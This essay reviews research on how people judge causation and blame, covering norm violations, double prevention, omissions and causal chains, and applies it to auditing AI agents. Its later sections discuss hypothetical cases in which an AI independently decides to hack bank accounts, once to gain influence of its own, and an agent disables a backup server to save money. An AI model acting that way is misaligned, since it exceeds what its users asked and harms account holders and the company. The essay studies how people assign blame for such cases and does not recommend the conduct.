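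| Version | Icard and colleagues: Jane, Lauren | Quillien and Lucas: Jane, Lauren |
|---|---|---|
| Both logins needed, Jane breaks the rule | .99, .19 | .95, .28 |
| Both logins needed, nobody breaks a rule | .91, .91 | .70, .70 |
| Either login enough, Jane breaks the rule | .10, .90 | .14, .49 |

The two models rank the women in the same order throughout. Quillien and Lucas's model gives less extreme scores when nobody breaks a rule, but those scores are still much too high to match the judgments of people who deny that either woman was a cause.

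The models differ more when either event alone is enough to cause the outcome. In *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, an event's rating rose as the other event became rarer. Quillien and Lucas's correlation can produce this pattern, but Icard and colleagues' formula cannot, because its score for an event depends only on that event's own probability.

Quillien and Lucas also reanalysed nine data sets and found that both models fitted them well. Their model, which needs no separate term for criticality, did slightly better on the blame and responsibility ratings from the team games than the combination of formal score and criticality that Lagnado and colleagues designed for such games. They report that their new experiments, designed to distinguish the models, favoured theirs.

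In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), Rehder, Zheng and colleagues tested a harder case, in which causes worked only some of the time. They taught 47 students how four hormones affect one another in mice, then asked each student 56 questions about probabilities, what would have happened otherwise, and which hormones were responsible for an outcome. Quillien and Lucas's model tied for the best fit with a model that replaced s with a limited number of mental samples that start from what actually happened.

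For the questions about responsible hormones, the two models' predictions correlated at about .95 with the average answers, but only at .73 with a typical student's answers. Among other errors, both models underestimated how much credit students gave a hormone that acted only through another when all four were present. Every model in the comparison used the same correlation to turn imagined situations into a causal score, so the study did not test that step against Icard and colleagues' formula. The study also involved no rules, so it doesn't show how to represent Jane's disobedience.

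### Three explanations of why norms matter

Icard, Kominsky and their colleagues hold that norms affect which alternatives come to mind. When Jane breaks a rule, people readily imagine her obeying it, notice that the computer would not have crashed if she had, and call her a cause.

In *Causation, Norm Violation and Culpable Control*, Alicke, Rose and Bloom extend Alicke's account of negligence to causation. They argue that people decide to blame first, then exaggerate the wrongdoer's causal role to justify the blame. Sytsma and Livengood defend a third view, that the everyday word "cause" already means something close to "is responsible for". If they are right, people who deny that Lauren caused the crash are using the word correctly and without bias.

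The reversal is the best evidence for the first explanation. If people inflated causation to support blame, or used "cause" to mean responsibility, Billy's disobedience should have raised his rating whether the detector needed one person or two. Superseding also occurs when there is little to blame anyone for. When the outcome was good because the deleted emails contained viruses, Billy's violation still lowered Suzy's rating from 4.27 to 2.90.

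Judgments about the future provide further support. In *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021) showed 275 people videos of balls moving towards a goal. Before each video, the researchers stated a norm, for instance that the balls were not supposed to collide or that a paddle was supposed to block a tube. The video stopped before a ball reached the goal, and participants chose what *will cause* it to get there. Participants chose an event more often when it violated the norm. Nothing had gone wrong yet and there was nobody to blame, although Henne and colleagues accept that some blame theories might be extended to anticipated blame.

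Other findings fit Alicke and colleagues' explanation better. In one of their stories, a homeowner shoots a man he takes for an intruder, who is either a dangerous criminal or a doctor who has come to feed a neighbour's cat. The homeowner knows and does the same things in both versions, but on a scale from 0 to 9, his average causal rating was 6.6 for shooting the criminal and 8.4 for shooting the doctor, and his blame rating rose from 3.3 to 7.1. No model in this section has a variable for how likeable the victim is. However, when a burst blood vessel in the brain would have killed the victim at the same moment anyway, the causal ratings were 4.8 and 5.1, which is not a significant difference.

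Alicke and colleagues also found that unusual conduct does not always make someone more of a cause. In a story about an exam graded on a curve, a student's high mark keeps a classmate out of medical school. When the student was honest, people rated him as less of a cause if everyone else on his floor had cheated than if they had all been honest too. His honesty was rare in the first case, but also admirable. A model that merges rarity and wrongdoing into one number would have to separate the two.

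The main support for the view that "cause" means responsibility comes from the versions without a policy, where people denied that Lauren caused the crash even when she was the only employee logging in. When Livengood and colleagues asked another group whether the system had crashed *because* Lauren logged in, the average rating was 4.03, compared with 2.70 for whether she had *caused* it. They also varied whether logging in was typical for Lauren or for her colleagues, which made no notable difference, whereas adding a prohibition raised her rating by about three points every time. Icard and colleagues did find an effect of improbability using the word "caused", so rarity may matter for some events but make little difference to how people judge an employee's conduct.

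None of the three explanations covers all of this. The reversal is hard to explain by blame, and the likeable-victim finding is hard to explain by imagined alternatives. Icard and colleagues allow that several processes may be involved. The explanation matters for an audit because an auditor has some reason to copy the ratings if norms direct attention to useful alternatives, but would build a bias into the tool by copying them if dislike of the outcome inflates them.

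### Someone has to supply the norms

Whichever explanation is right, a model that fits these ratings needs the norms as input. Jane scores .99 because the modeller entered .1 for her login, and the modeller entered .1 because the policy forbade her to log in. An auditor can use the score to see how a violation combines with the structure of the case, but citing it as evidence that Jane did wrong would be circular.

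The figure of .1 is also hard to justify. A log could show how often Jane usually logs in, and a list of permissions could show whether she is allowed to, but neither determines how to combine the two. Icard and colleagues leave that question open. They describe an experiment in which professors always took a receptionist's pens against the rules, while administrators were allowed to take them but never did. People still tended to say that a professor, rather than an administrator, had caused the shortage. The prohibition therefore outweighed frequency, but the result does not show by how much.

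The choice of number affects Lauren more than Jane. If the modeller enters .5 for Jane's login instead of .1, Jane's score falls only from .99 to .95, while Lauren's rises from .19 to .55. Lauren obeyed the policy, but her score depends heavily on how seriously the modeller takes Jane's disobedience. A company that writes the rules for both its own software agent and a supplier's could exploit this by forbidding the supplier's agent to do something both agents need to do, which would lower its own agent's score for any resulting failure.

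People also disagree about the norms. Icard and colleagues cite a study of abortion and euthanasia in which people with opposing moral views gave correspondingly opposed answers about what the people involved had caused. A model fitted to one group's answers would mispredict the other's, even if both groups accepted the same facts and equations. An auditor can at least keep causal dependence separate from norms by first using a definition without normality to find which acts the outcome depended on, and then stating which rules those acts broke and who made the rules.

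## A blocked catch and a neglected plant, where harm comes from stopping help or doing nothing

Lauren and Jane each did something that helped to crash the system, but people can also contribute to a harm by stopping someone who would have prevented it, or by doing nothing when they could have prevented it themselves. *Double Prevention, Causal Judgments, and Counterfactuals* (Henne and O'Neill, 2022) uses a story about a spilled beer. Mike accidentally knocks against a bottle. Jack is just about to catch it when Peter accidentally knocks into him, and the beer spills. Philosophers call this double prevention, because Peter prevents Jack from preventing the spill.

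### Why the definition ranks Mike and Peter equally

A simple model has five variables:

- M: Mike knocks the bottle.
- J: Jack tries to catch it.
- P: Peter knocks into Jack.
- C: Jack is in a position to stop the fall. C = J and not P.
- S: the beer spills. S = M and not C.

Mike knocked the bottle, Jack moved to catch it, and Peter knocked into Jack, so the catch failed (C = 0) and the bottle spilled (S = 1). If Mike had not knocked the bottle, it would not have spilled. If Peter had not knocked into Jack, Jack would have caught it (C = 1), which would also have prevented the spill. Mike and Peter both pass the but-for test, so both are causes under every version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

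In four main experiments and three supplementary ones, Henne and O'Neill confirmed that people tend to say that Mike caused the spill and Peter did not. O'Neill, Henne and colleagues repeated the test with 626 people in *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* (2025). Each person rated either Mike or Peter as a cause on a scale from 0 to 1. Mike's average rating was .80 and Peter's was .44, a little below the neutral point of .5.

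One explanation is that Mike touched the bottle and Peter did not. Some philosophers and psychologists conclude that people have a second concept of causation, based on the transfer of force. If so, the Halpern-Pearl definition, which is based only on dependence, would miss part of what people mean by "cause". But force does not settle every case of double prevention. *Causal reasoning with forces* notes that someone who knocks out a post naturally counts as causing the roof to collapse, while someone who pulls a plug only allows the water to drain.

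O'Neill and colleagues tested the force explanation by changing the facts about Jack, who never touches the bottle. In both new versions, Peter pushes Jack on purpose.

| Version | Mike | Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Peter knocks into Jack by accident | .80 | .44 |
| Peter pushes Jack, a skilled juggler who can easily reach the bottle | .69 | .60 |
| Peter pushes Jack, who is slow and can hardly reach the bottle | .80 | .53 |

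The gap between Mike and Peter was three times as large when Jack was unlikely to succeed. The physical contact was the same in both versions, so a theory based on force alone has trouble explaining the difference.

A second experiment used five new stories and about 2,000 people. In one, paperwork always makes James tired, and a barista secretly gives him decaffeinated coffee. James either drinks coffee every day or almost never does. Across the five stories, when the thing that would have prevented the outcome, such as regular coffee, was routine, people rated whoever blocked it at .82 and the original cause, such as the paperwork, at .67. When it was unusual, the ratings were .71 and .73. The overall evidence for a reversal was weak because the stories differed, but four of the five showed it clearly when the thing blocked was routine.

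### Imagining what Jack would have done

Quillien and Lucas's model, in which people imagine alternatives and notice what goes together with the outcome, can reproduce this pattern. O'Neill, Quillien and Henne (2022), in *A Counterfactual Model of Causal Judgments in Double Prevention*, derived how much difference each man makes across the imagined situations:

difference Mike makes = 1 − j × (1 − p)

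difference Peter makes = m × j

Here m, j and p are the probabilities with which people imagine Mike knocking the bottle, Jack going for it and Peter getting in the way. Peter matters only when Mike knocks the bottle and Jack would otherwise catch it. Suppose m is .9 and p is .1. If people seldom imagine Jack going for the bottle, with j at .1, Mike makes a difference of .91 and Peter .09. If j is .9, Mike makes a difference of .19 and Peter .81. The model then converts these differences into correlations, which does not change their order in this example.

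Real ratings moved much less than that. Researchers also had to estimate the probabilities from the ratings themselves, and in the beer experiment they fitted four probabilities to four averages, so the close fit is weak evidence for the model. Its prediction of the direction of the change is better evidence.

The way an investigator asks the question can also change the answer. In one of Henne and O'Neill's experiments, 408 people watched a video with the same structure as the beer story. Some described what had happened, while others imagined what would have happened without the blocking event, which corresponds to Peter's role in the story. The model that O'Neill and colleagues fitted to the answers estimates .89 for the original cause and .44 for the blocking event among people who described the video, and .78 and .59 among those who imagined the alternative. An audit form that prompts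 investigators to run the but-for test on every suspect would probably raise their ratings of people like Peter.

The order of events also affects people's causal judgments. Quillien, O'Neill and Henne reanalysed experiments by Thanawala and Erb in *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*. In the scenario, Anna puts a package on a conveyor belt, Brad turns on a scanner that would block it, and Clara unplugs the scanner. People considered Clara more of a cause of the package getting through than Anna when Clara acted last, but less of one when she acted earlier. Quillien and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to imagine recent events going differently. A model with this assumption correlated with the average ratings at .88, compared with .81 for one that gave later events a higher causal rating. Order can't be the whole explanation, though,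 because Peter also acted last and people still named Mike.

### Everyone who did not water the plant

Omissions create a different problem for the definition. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, discuss a homeowner who goes on holiday in hot, dry weather. A neighbour does not water her flowers, and they die. Suppose that instead of a neighbour there is a gardener, G, who agreed to water them, and a stranger, X, who lives across town. With H for hot weather and D for the death of the flowers, the equation is:

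D = H and not G and not X

The flowers would have survived if either person had watered them. In *Joseph Y. Halpern, Actual Causality*, their review of Halpern's book, Rosenberg and Glymour explain that the definition applies to things that did not happen as well as things that did. The gardener's omission, the stranger's omission and the weather are therefore all causes, each with a degree of responsibility of 1. The same is true of anyone else the modeller adds who could have watered the flowers, just as each of fifty bystanders scores 1 for not stopping an attack. A modeller can shorten the list by leaving out the stranger, but would then be deciding who is responsible before applying the definition.

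Philosophers disagree about which omissions are causes. Some say none are, and some say all are. Others give omissions a secondary status, or count them only when someone had a duty to act. Halpern and Hitchcock show that ranking situations by normality can produce any of these answers. If doing nothing is always more normal than acting, no omission is a cause. If the gardener watering the flowers is more normal than the gardener not watering them, but the reverse is true for the stranger, only the gardener's omission is a cause.

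Experiments suggest that people's own ranking depends on duty. In *Cause by Omission and Norm*, Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016) told 65 people about a machine that broke down because neither Janet nor Kate had put oil in it. Janet was always supposed to do it. When Kate was her backup, 92 per cent agreed that Kate's omission had caused the breakdown, but only 21 per cent did when it wasn't Kate's job. The formal score is 1 in both versions, because oil from either woman would have saved the machine. About 95 per cent named Janet as a cause whether or not Kate shared the duty.

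People can judge an omission to be a cause even when nobody was explicitly assigned to act. In a story about an invented ball game, Zach does not warn his teammate Harmon about an opponent, who then knocks Harmon out of the game. When the rules allowed teammates to talk, 72 per cent of people said Zach's silence caused Harmon to be knocked out, compared with 24 per cent when the rules forbade talking.

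The answers might have reflected the wording of the questions rather than people's view of causation, so Henne and colleagues also used a memory test. In it, 136 people read that Kate's omission had "allowed" the machine to break down, and later had to fill in that verb from memory. When Kate had a duty, 71 per cent wrongly remembered some form of "cause", compared with 48 per cent when she had none.

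An audit's result can depend on whether "normal" behaviour means what an agent should do or what it usually does. Livengood asked Halpern and Hitchcock about a neighbour who has agreed to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable. They suspect that she would be just as culpable as a reliable one, but that people might call her less of a cause and partly blame the result on the homeowner's choice of helper. If an audit tool measured normality by frequency, an AI agent that regularly neglected its work could be excused because neglect was normal for it.

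Formal measures of harm need a similar choice. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) compares what an agent did with a default action. Alice does Bob no harm by keeping golf clubs she has no obligation to give him, because the default is not to give them. She does harm him if she robs him of his own clubs, because the default is not to rob him. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead sets a default level of welfare. In both cases, the modeller supplies the standard that separates harming someone from failing to help.

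### Changing a switch or leaving it alone

People rate an action as more of a cause than an omission, even when both have the same effect. *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment* (Henne, Niemi and colleagues, 2019) includes a story about Ned, whose motorboat starts only if the motor is in the lock position. Ned either moves it into that position or finds it there and leaves it alone. Across three such stories and 806 people, agreement that the outcome happened because of what the person did averaged 6.25 out of 7 for actions and 5.75 for inactions.

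The difference reversed when something else was also enough to produce the outcome. When either a locked motor or a gear in neutral was enough for the boat to start, and both were present, the average was 2.72 for actions and 4.11 for inactions. Both patterns appeared again in another experiment with 1,695 people and new stories.

Icard and colleagues' formula accounts for the reversal if people find it easier to imagine someone not acting than to imagine an inactive person acting. An action then has a lower p than an inaction, as Billy's disobedience did in the motion detector story. But when Henne and colleagues asked people directly how relevant these alternatives were, the answers did not differ between actions and inactions, so the explanation remains uncertain.

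People also tend to judge harmful actions as morally worse than equally harmful omissions, and some studies suggest that causal judgements help explain why. Henne and colleagues expect this moral difference to reverse as well when the outcome is overdetermined, but they did not test this, so the motorboat result is not a reason to blame silent agents more than active ones.

### A backup switched off and an alarm not raised

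Suppose a company has a main server and a standby that takes over if the main one fails. An AI agent switches off the standby to save money. An hour later, a disk in the main server fails for an unrelated reason, and the company loses a day's orders.

The disk fault corresponds to Mike, the standby to Jack, and the agent to Peter. The orders would have survived if either the fault or the agent's act had not occurred, so both score 1. If people judged this case as they judge Mike and Peter, they would consider the fault the greater cause, especially since the agent acted before it. A purely structural rule would then overstate the agent's causal role. But if the standby had always worked and the agent broke a rule by switching it off, people might see the agent as the greater cause, as they did with the barista. The rule would then understate the agent's role by scoring it the same as the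 fault.

Blame has to be assessed separately from causation because it applies to the agent and not to the disk. If the agent believed that the disk had a 1 per cent chance of failing while the standby was off, and that leaving the standby on had no downside for it, its degree of blameworthiness for the loss is .01. If it knew that the disk was already failing, its blameworthiness is close to 1. The belief-based score is therefore higher when the agent disables the backup after the trouble has started, and people's causal ratings for Clara showed the same pattern.

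Suppose a second agent does not raise an alarm when the disk starts to report errors, and an alarm would have saved the orders. The structural score is 1 whatever that agent's job was. If its job was to monitor the disk, it is like the gardener, and people would probably agree that its silence was a cause. The rule correctly counts this agent as a cause but does not single it out, because every other agent that could have raised the alarm also scores 1. If the second agent's job was to send invoices and nobody expected it to watch the disk, it is like the stranger, and a score of 1 is much too high. The degree of blameworthiness does not fix this, because two agents that expect the same loss and could prevent it with the same effort get the same score even if only one had a duty to act.

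Counting only assigned duties would be too lenient. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that people might also call a neighbour's omission a cause if she saw the flowers wilting and could easily have watered them. An invoicing agent that read the error reports and could have forwarded them in one message is in a similar position. Zach's case suggests that permission to speak to a teammate may be enough to create an expectation. An auditor therefore needs to know which agent had the job of reporting the errors and which agents saw them and were free to report them.

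## An AI hacks bank accounts for its user, where human and machine act in turn

With AI agents, one party often acts because another told it to, whereas Lauren did not tell Jane to log in and the gardener did not tell the stranger to leave the flowers alone. Such an instruction creates a causal chain, in which the instruction leads to the act and the act leads to the harm. People's judgements of two humans in such a chain are a baseline for seeing what changes when one of them is an AI.

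### A killer who acts on instructions

In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026) told participants about a murder trial. Adam contacted Ben online, met him, gave him specific instructions for attacking Veronica and told him to make it look like an accident. Ben attacked her, and she died. Ben said he would not have done it without Adam's instructions, and Adam said that Ben's actions were the main cause.

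If A stands for the instructions, B for the attack and D for the death, the equations are B = A and D = B. Removing either the instructions or the attack prevents the death, so Adam and Ben both pass the but-for test, and each is a cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. The same would be true of every link in a longer chain, as long as each event depended on the one before it.

In the first of four experiments, 90 people rated how much each man caused the outcome, was to blame and deserved punishment, once freely and once with ratings that had to add up to 100. Cheung and colleagues converted the free ratings to shares of 100 and averaged the two sets. Ben, the executor, had a 58.4 share for cause, against 41.6 for Adam. The gap was narrower for blame, at 54.2 to 45.8, and about the same for punishment. The shares show only how people divided the blame between the two men, not how much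 they thought each deserved. The later experiments used free ratings, and people again rated the executor higher.

The fourth experiment, with 384 people, included the but-for question. On average, participants put the chance of the harm at 14.8 per cent without the instigator and 22.6 per cent without the executor. They therefore considered the instigator more necessary, yet they rated the executor as more of a cause and more to blame. They also thought it 68.6 per cent likely that the instigator would have asked someone else if the executor had refused.

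A modeller can add that replacement. Suppose that someone else, R, would certainly have attacked Veronica if Ben had refused:

R = A and not B

D = B or R

Without Adam nobody attacks, so he still scores 1. Without Ben the replacement kills her, so the death depends on Ben only if we hold fixed the fact that no replacement attacked. Ben therefore scores 1 by Chockler and Halpern's count and 1/2 by Alechina and colleagues' count, which includes the fact held fixed. In this more realistic model, the two men tie on the first count, and Adam ranks above Ben on the second, the opposite of how participants ranked them.

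Participants took replacement into account mainly when judging the instigator. The more likely they thought he was to hire someone else, the more they blamed him. Their answers about replacement did not significantly predict their ratings of the executor. In Wu and Gerstenberg's shipbuilding story, by contrast, people held a helper less responsible when replacements were available.

### Intention and closeness to the harm

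Ben may have been judged more harshly because he was closer to the death. To test this, Cheung and colleagues added a step to the stories read by some of the 256 people in their second experiment. In the story about Veronica, she survives the attack with a permanently damaged leg, which later makes her fall down the stairs and die. The extra step slightly lowered both men's ratings for cause and punishment but had no significant effect on blame, and the executor's ratings remained higher. In the fourth experiment, where the stories stated what each man intended, the extra step had no significant effect on any of the three ratings.

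Intention mattered more. In the third experiment, 136 people read that Adam told Ben either to kill Veronica or only to rough her up, and that Ben either meant to kill her or did so by accident. When Adam wanted her dead, ratings of the two men did not differ significantly. When he wanted her only injured, people judged him less harshly than Ben. In the fourth experiment, the gap again narrowed when the instigator intended the death, and it widened when the executor did.

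Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness correctly rises with how likely Adam thinks Veronica's death is. If he orders a beating that he thinks has a 5 per cent chance of killing her, he scores about .05 for her death, and if he orders a murder that he expects Ben to carry out, he scores close to 1. But .05 is far too low, since 45.5 per cent of participants gave Adam the maximum blame rating even when he had ordered only a beating, compared with 72.7 per cent who gave it to Ben.

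The third experiment also asked participants to draw the causal structure of the story. Most drew a chain from Adam to Ben to the death, and about a third of those added an arrow directly from Adam to the death. Participants' drawings showed no sign of affecting how they divided causation between the two men. If that is right, a better diagram will not explain the preference for Ben.

Some of it may come from the order of events. *The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues, 2014) used a story in which two employees independently log in to a central computer and so trigger an empty email. When they logged in at the same moment, 81.5 per cent of people said that both had caused the email. When one logged in half an hour after the other, only about 40 per cent said so, and a similar number named the later employee alone. This preference for the later employee almost disappeared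 if only the earlier one had broken a rule. Adam and Ben both did wrong, so nothing in their story offsets the tendency to pick the person who acted last.

Cheung and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that small changes in how Ben attacked would have altered Veronica's injuries more than small changes in Adam's instructions would have. This is the "how" test from the billiard experiments, and it requires a model that records more than whether she died. They also point out that Ben had the last chance to prevent the harm.

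The preference for blaming Ben does not match the law. According to Cheung and colleagues, criminal law in the United States and the United Kingdom generally treats someone who hires a killer as at least as culpable as the killer, and often more so. The formal model's tie is therefore closer to the law than people's ranking is, and an auditor who adjusted the score to fit people's ratings would move it further from the law.

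### People who deny that a middle link is a cause

Ben knew what he was doing, but when an intermediary doesn't, people may deny that it caused the outcome. Livengood and Sytsma described a mother, Amy, who poisons her daughter's cup and leaves town. The babysitter, Courtney, serves the girl juice in the cup, and the girl dies. People tended to agree that Amy caused the death, and most denied that Courtney did. The girl would have lived without the juice, so the Halpern-Pearl definition counts Courtney as a cause with a score of 1. Her degree of *blame* is 0 because she didn't know the cup was poisoned. Degree of blame, which takes her beliefs into account, matches people's answers better, even though they were asked about cause.

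The same researchers asked 51 people about a man, Trent, who shoots his father. Most agreed that Trent caused the death, but people tended to deny that the gun's hammer or the gunpowder did, and they were divided about the bullet. However, when 52 students rated 28 statements covering every link in the chain, such as that releasing the hammer caused the death, most agreed with each one. People seem to accept the middle links as causes when they are led through the whole mechanism, and if asked only about the death, they may answer as if the question were who is responsible for it.

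An AI that carries out a harmful order could resemble the hammer, Courtney or Ben. The formal score is 1 in all three cases, so an auditor can't use it to decide which comparison fits.

### Who chose the crime

Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments on this question, all using versions of their bank-hacking story. In the first, the user asks a widely available AI system to "generate money quickly", and the AI works out for itself that the best way is to hack hundreds of bank accounts. On average, the 50 participants rated the AI 80.4 for cause and 78.4 for blame, and the user 42.2 for cause and 45 for blame.

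The second experiment varied how much the AI decided. When the user ordered the hacking, people blamed him far more than the AI. When he only asked for money and the AI chose how to get it, the order reversed, with 73.7 for the AI and 49.7 for him. In a third version, the AI chose the goal as well. The user mentioned that he hoped to fund a political campaign, and the AI inferred that money would increase its own influence and robbed the bank. The ratings were almost the same, at 73.2 for the AI and 49.4 for the user. People gave the user almost half the maximum blame even though he had only talked about his plans.

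The third experiment swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and the human hacked the bank. The table shows the average blame ratings from the second and third experiments.

| Instruction | Who instructs whom | Instructor's blame | Executor's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the bank | Human instructs AI | 87 | 47 |
| Hack the bank | AI instructs human | 57 | 87 |
| Make money | Human instructs AI | 50 | 74 |
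| Make money | AI instructs human | 26 | 94 |

People blamed a human between 20 and 40 points more than an AI that had played the same part. When the instruction named the crime, they blamed the human more than the AI, whichever role the human had. When it did not, they gave more blame to whoever had chosen the crime, human or AI. In the chain model, all eight scores are 1, so the model reflects none of these differences.

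Adding beliefs to the model improves its predictions for the lower half of the table. A user who asks for money without imagining a crime has a degree of blame near 0, and an AI that plans the theft and expects it to work has one near 1. This order matches people's judgments, though they blamed the user much more than the model does. In the upper half, the human who gives the order and the AI that obeys it both know what is about to happen, so both score about 1, and the model doesn't explain the 40-point gap between them.

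Participants also rated how foreseeable the losses were to each party, and these ratings correlate with blame at .96 across the eight averages in the table. But an auditor who used them as the probabilities in the formula could not explain why people judge human and machine differently, because the ratings already contain that difference. People thought the losses less foreseeable to an AI that hacked on orders (52) than to a human who did so (76). If Alicke is right that blame comes first, the ratings might even reflect a decision about whom to blame.

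Carro and Lagnado attribute the pattern to autonomy. A human can refuse a criminal order, so carrying it out suggests that they share the aim. People may see an AI that obeys the same order as a mechanism that passes on the user's intention, which would make it more like the gun than like Ben. That description doesn't fit an AI that chooses the crime itself.

### A developer, and an AI in two parts

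The fourth experiment added the company that built the AI. In one version, the company's own tests had shown that the system could identify banking infrastructure and suggest attacks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the company had not tested the system adequately. These are the average blame ratings.

| Version | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
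| User dictates the hacking, developer ignored its tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chooses the hacking, developer tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |

When the AI chose the crime, participants blamed the developer even more than the AI that carried it out. Their reactions do not fit the idea of a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is answerable for what an autonomous system does.

In the version where the AI chose the crime, the user's blame rating fell from 50 in the second experiment to 36 when the story included a developer, and his causal rating fell from 51 to 38. The AI's ratings did not change significantly. Adding a human to the story seems to take blame from the other human and not from the machine, but the evidence is weak. The user's ratings did not fall significantly more than the AI's. The story in the second experiment also mentioned the user's political campaign, which the developer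 story left out. The first experiment left it out too, and the user's ratings there were already lower than in the second, at 45 for blame and 42 for cause.

Participants again ranked the user, developer and AI differently on the but-for question than in their causal ratings. When the user dictated the hacking, they thought the losses would have been 59 per cent likely without him, 29 per cent without the developer and 24 per cent without the AI, yet they rated him the greatest cause.

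In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components. A language model turned the user's request into steps, and an "agentic tool" took the login details and transferred the money. When the user had asked only for money, people again blamed the component that performed the act more than the one that directed it, rating the tool 79 and the language model 70. When the user had specified the crime, the two components' blame ratings did not differ significantly.

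Describing the AI in two parts lowered blame for the user who had asked only for money. His rating was 28, compared with 45 and 50 in the earlier experiments, although he had done nothing different. The formal score is more stable. An extra link in the chain scores 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged, so nobody can lower a user's score by describing the software in more detail.

### Two drivers and one pedestrian

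In a car with shared control, one driver drives while the other watches and is supposed to step in. Neither instructs the other. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about crashes in which such a car kills a pedestrian. They varied whether each driver was a human or a machine.

In one kind of crash, the main driver stays on a course that will hit the pedestrian and the second driver fails to swerve. If E1 and E2 are the two errors, the death is D = E1 and E2. As in the wet forest, each error was necessary, so each driver scores 1. In the other kind, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver swerves into the pedestrian, so the second driver is the only cause.

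People's answers about the wrongful swerve were close to the formal answers. In the first experiment, with 786 participants, making the mistake raised a driver's rating by 64 points on a 100-point scale, and whether the driver was human made no reliable difference. The driver who had done nothing wrong still received around 20 points.

When both drivers erred, the human's ratings were 17 points higher than the machine's. Having a human as backup seemed to lower the machine's ratings. As the main driver, the machine averaged 57.2 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup. In a second experiment, a machine driving alone averaged 75.6. The formal score is 1 in all of these cases, because either the machine was the only driver or the death would not have happened without both errors.

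These figures combine ratings of blame with ratings of cause, and ratings of the car with ratings of the company that made it, so we can't tell from them which of these the presence of a human affects. The difference between human and machine also shrank considerably in later experiments, to about 11 points when the story looked like a newspaper report and 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The direction was consistent, but an effect of 2.6 points would rarely change an auditor's decision.

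The crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had this structure. A self-driving Uber car with a backup driver hit and killed a pedestrian crossing the street. According to Awad and colleagues, the car detected the need to brake a few seconds beforehand but did not brake, and the driver braked too late. If timely braking by either would have saved the pedestrian, both failures were but-for causes. A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal charges, but that decision does not settle who caused the death, so it does not contradict the formal score. The press concentrated on how distracted the driver had been, which resembles how participants responded in the experiments. Similarly, after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence for it.

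### Whether people are easier on machines

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) tested whether people blame machines less because they doubt that machines know anything. The 513 participants responded to a story about a single agent, Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is a man, a company or a robot, and either knows about the pollution or does not. In some versions, rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody falls ill. In others, a dry season leaves many people with serious health problems.

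Participants judged the act equally wrong whoever Jarvis was, and they ascribed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the man. But they blamed the robot somewhat less. A score built from beliefs cannot reproduce this difference, because the beliefs were the same. When the robot knew the risk, participants blamed it less if the pollution made people ill than if it did not, the reverse of how outcomes usually affect blame. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people become wary of letting the humans behind the robot escape responsibility.

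By contrast, Carro and Lagnado cite experiments from 2021 and 2025 in which people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (2026), 300 people read about a legal decision to which an AI contributed a little, a moderate amount or a lot. On a scale from 1 to 7, the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 and then 3.87, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 and then 4.76. The AI was rated more responsible than the human only when its involvement was high. The human's authority also varied between versions, so the results mainly confirm that people assign responsibility to whoever makes the decision, as they did when the AI chose to rob the bank.

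Ownership may also matter. In the three experiments of *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025), people never blamed agents that were someone's property more than they blamed the owners. The man in the bank story was one of millions of users of a system he didn't own, which may be part of why people blamed the AI more than him. A company that runs its own agent would be in the owner's position, so people might blame it more.

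### Which missing features a model could include

The chain model does not represent how reliably an instruction leads to harm, how free the executor was, or whether either party is human.

Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, call a causal link robust if the act would still have produced the outcome under many other background circumstances. Their example of a fragile link comes from a court case, *Regina v. Faulkner*. A lit match on a ship set fire to a cask of rum, the ship burned, the insurers lost a fortune, and one of their executives killed himself. Every step was necessary, so the match scores 1 for the suicide, but almost any change in the circumstances would have prevented the suicide.

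Robust links usually also make the outcome more probable, so Grinfeld and colleagues designed cases that separate robustness from probability. In one, job candidates revise for an exam on one of two topics without knowing which will come up. Splitting three days between both topics gives a 50 per cent chance of passing whichever comes up. Spending all three days on one topic gives a 70 per cent chance if it comes up and 30 per cent if it doesn't, which also averages 50 per cent if the topics are equally likely. People held a successful candidate more responsible for passing if the preparation would have worked equally well for both topics. A follow-up found this effect on judgements of responsibility, but not on judgements of how strongly the preparation had caused the result. These experiments were mostly about credit for success, so the size of any effect on blame is still unknown.

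A modeller could include robustness by listing background circumstances and counting those in which the act would still have led to the harm. The result depends on which circumstances the modeller chooses to list, but the calculation is simple.

Autonomy is harder, though the formula of Icard and colleagues offers a partial solution. Treat the harm as needing two things, the instruction and the executor's willingness to carry it out. Let u be how readily people imagine the instruction being given, and c how readily they imagine the executor going along with it. The formula then gives:

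strength of the instruction = (1 − u) + u × c

strength of the executor's choice = (1 − c) + c × u

The values of u and c below are invented, but they are plausible for the three stories.

| Story | u | c | Instruction | Executor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders an obedient AI to hack a bank | .10 | .95 | .995 | .145 |
| User asks for money and the AI decides to hack | .90 | .05 | .145 | .995 |
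| Adam orders Ben to kill | .10 | .10 | .910 | .910 |

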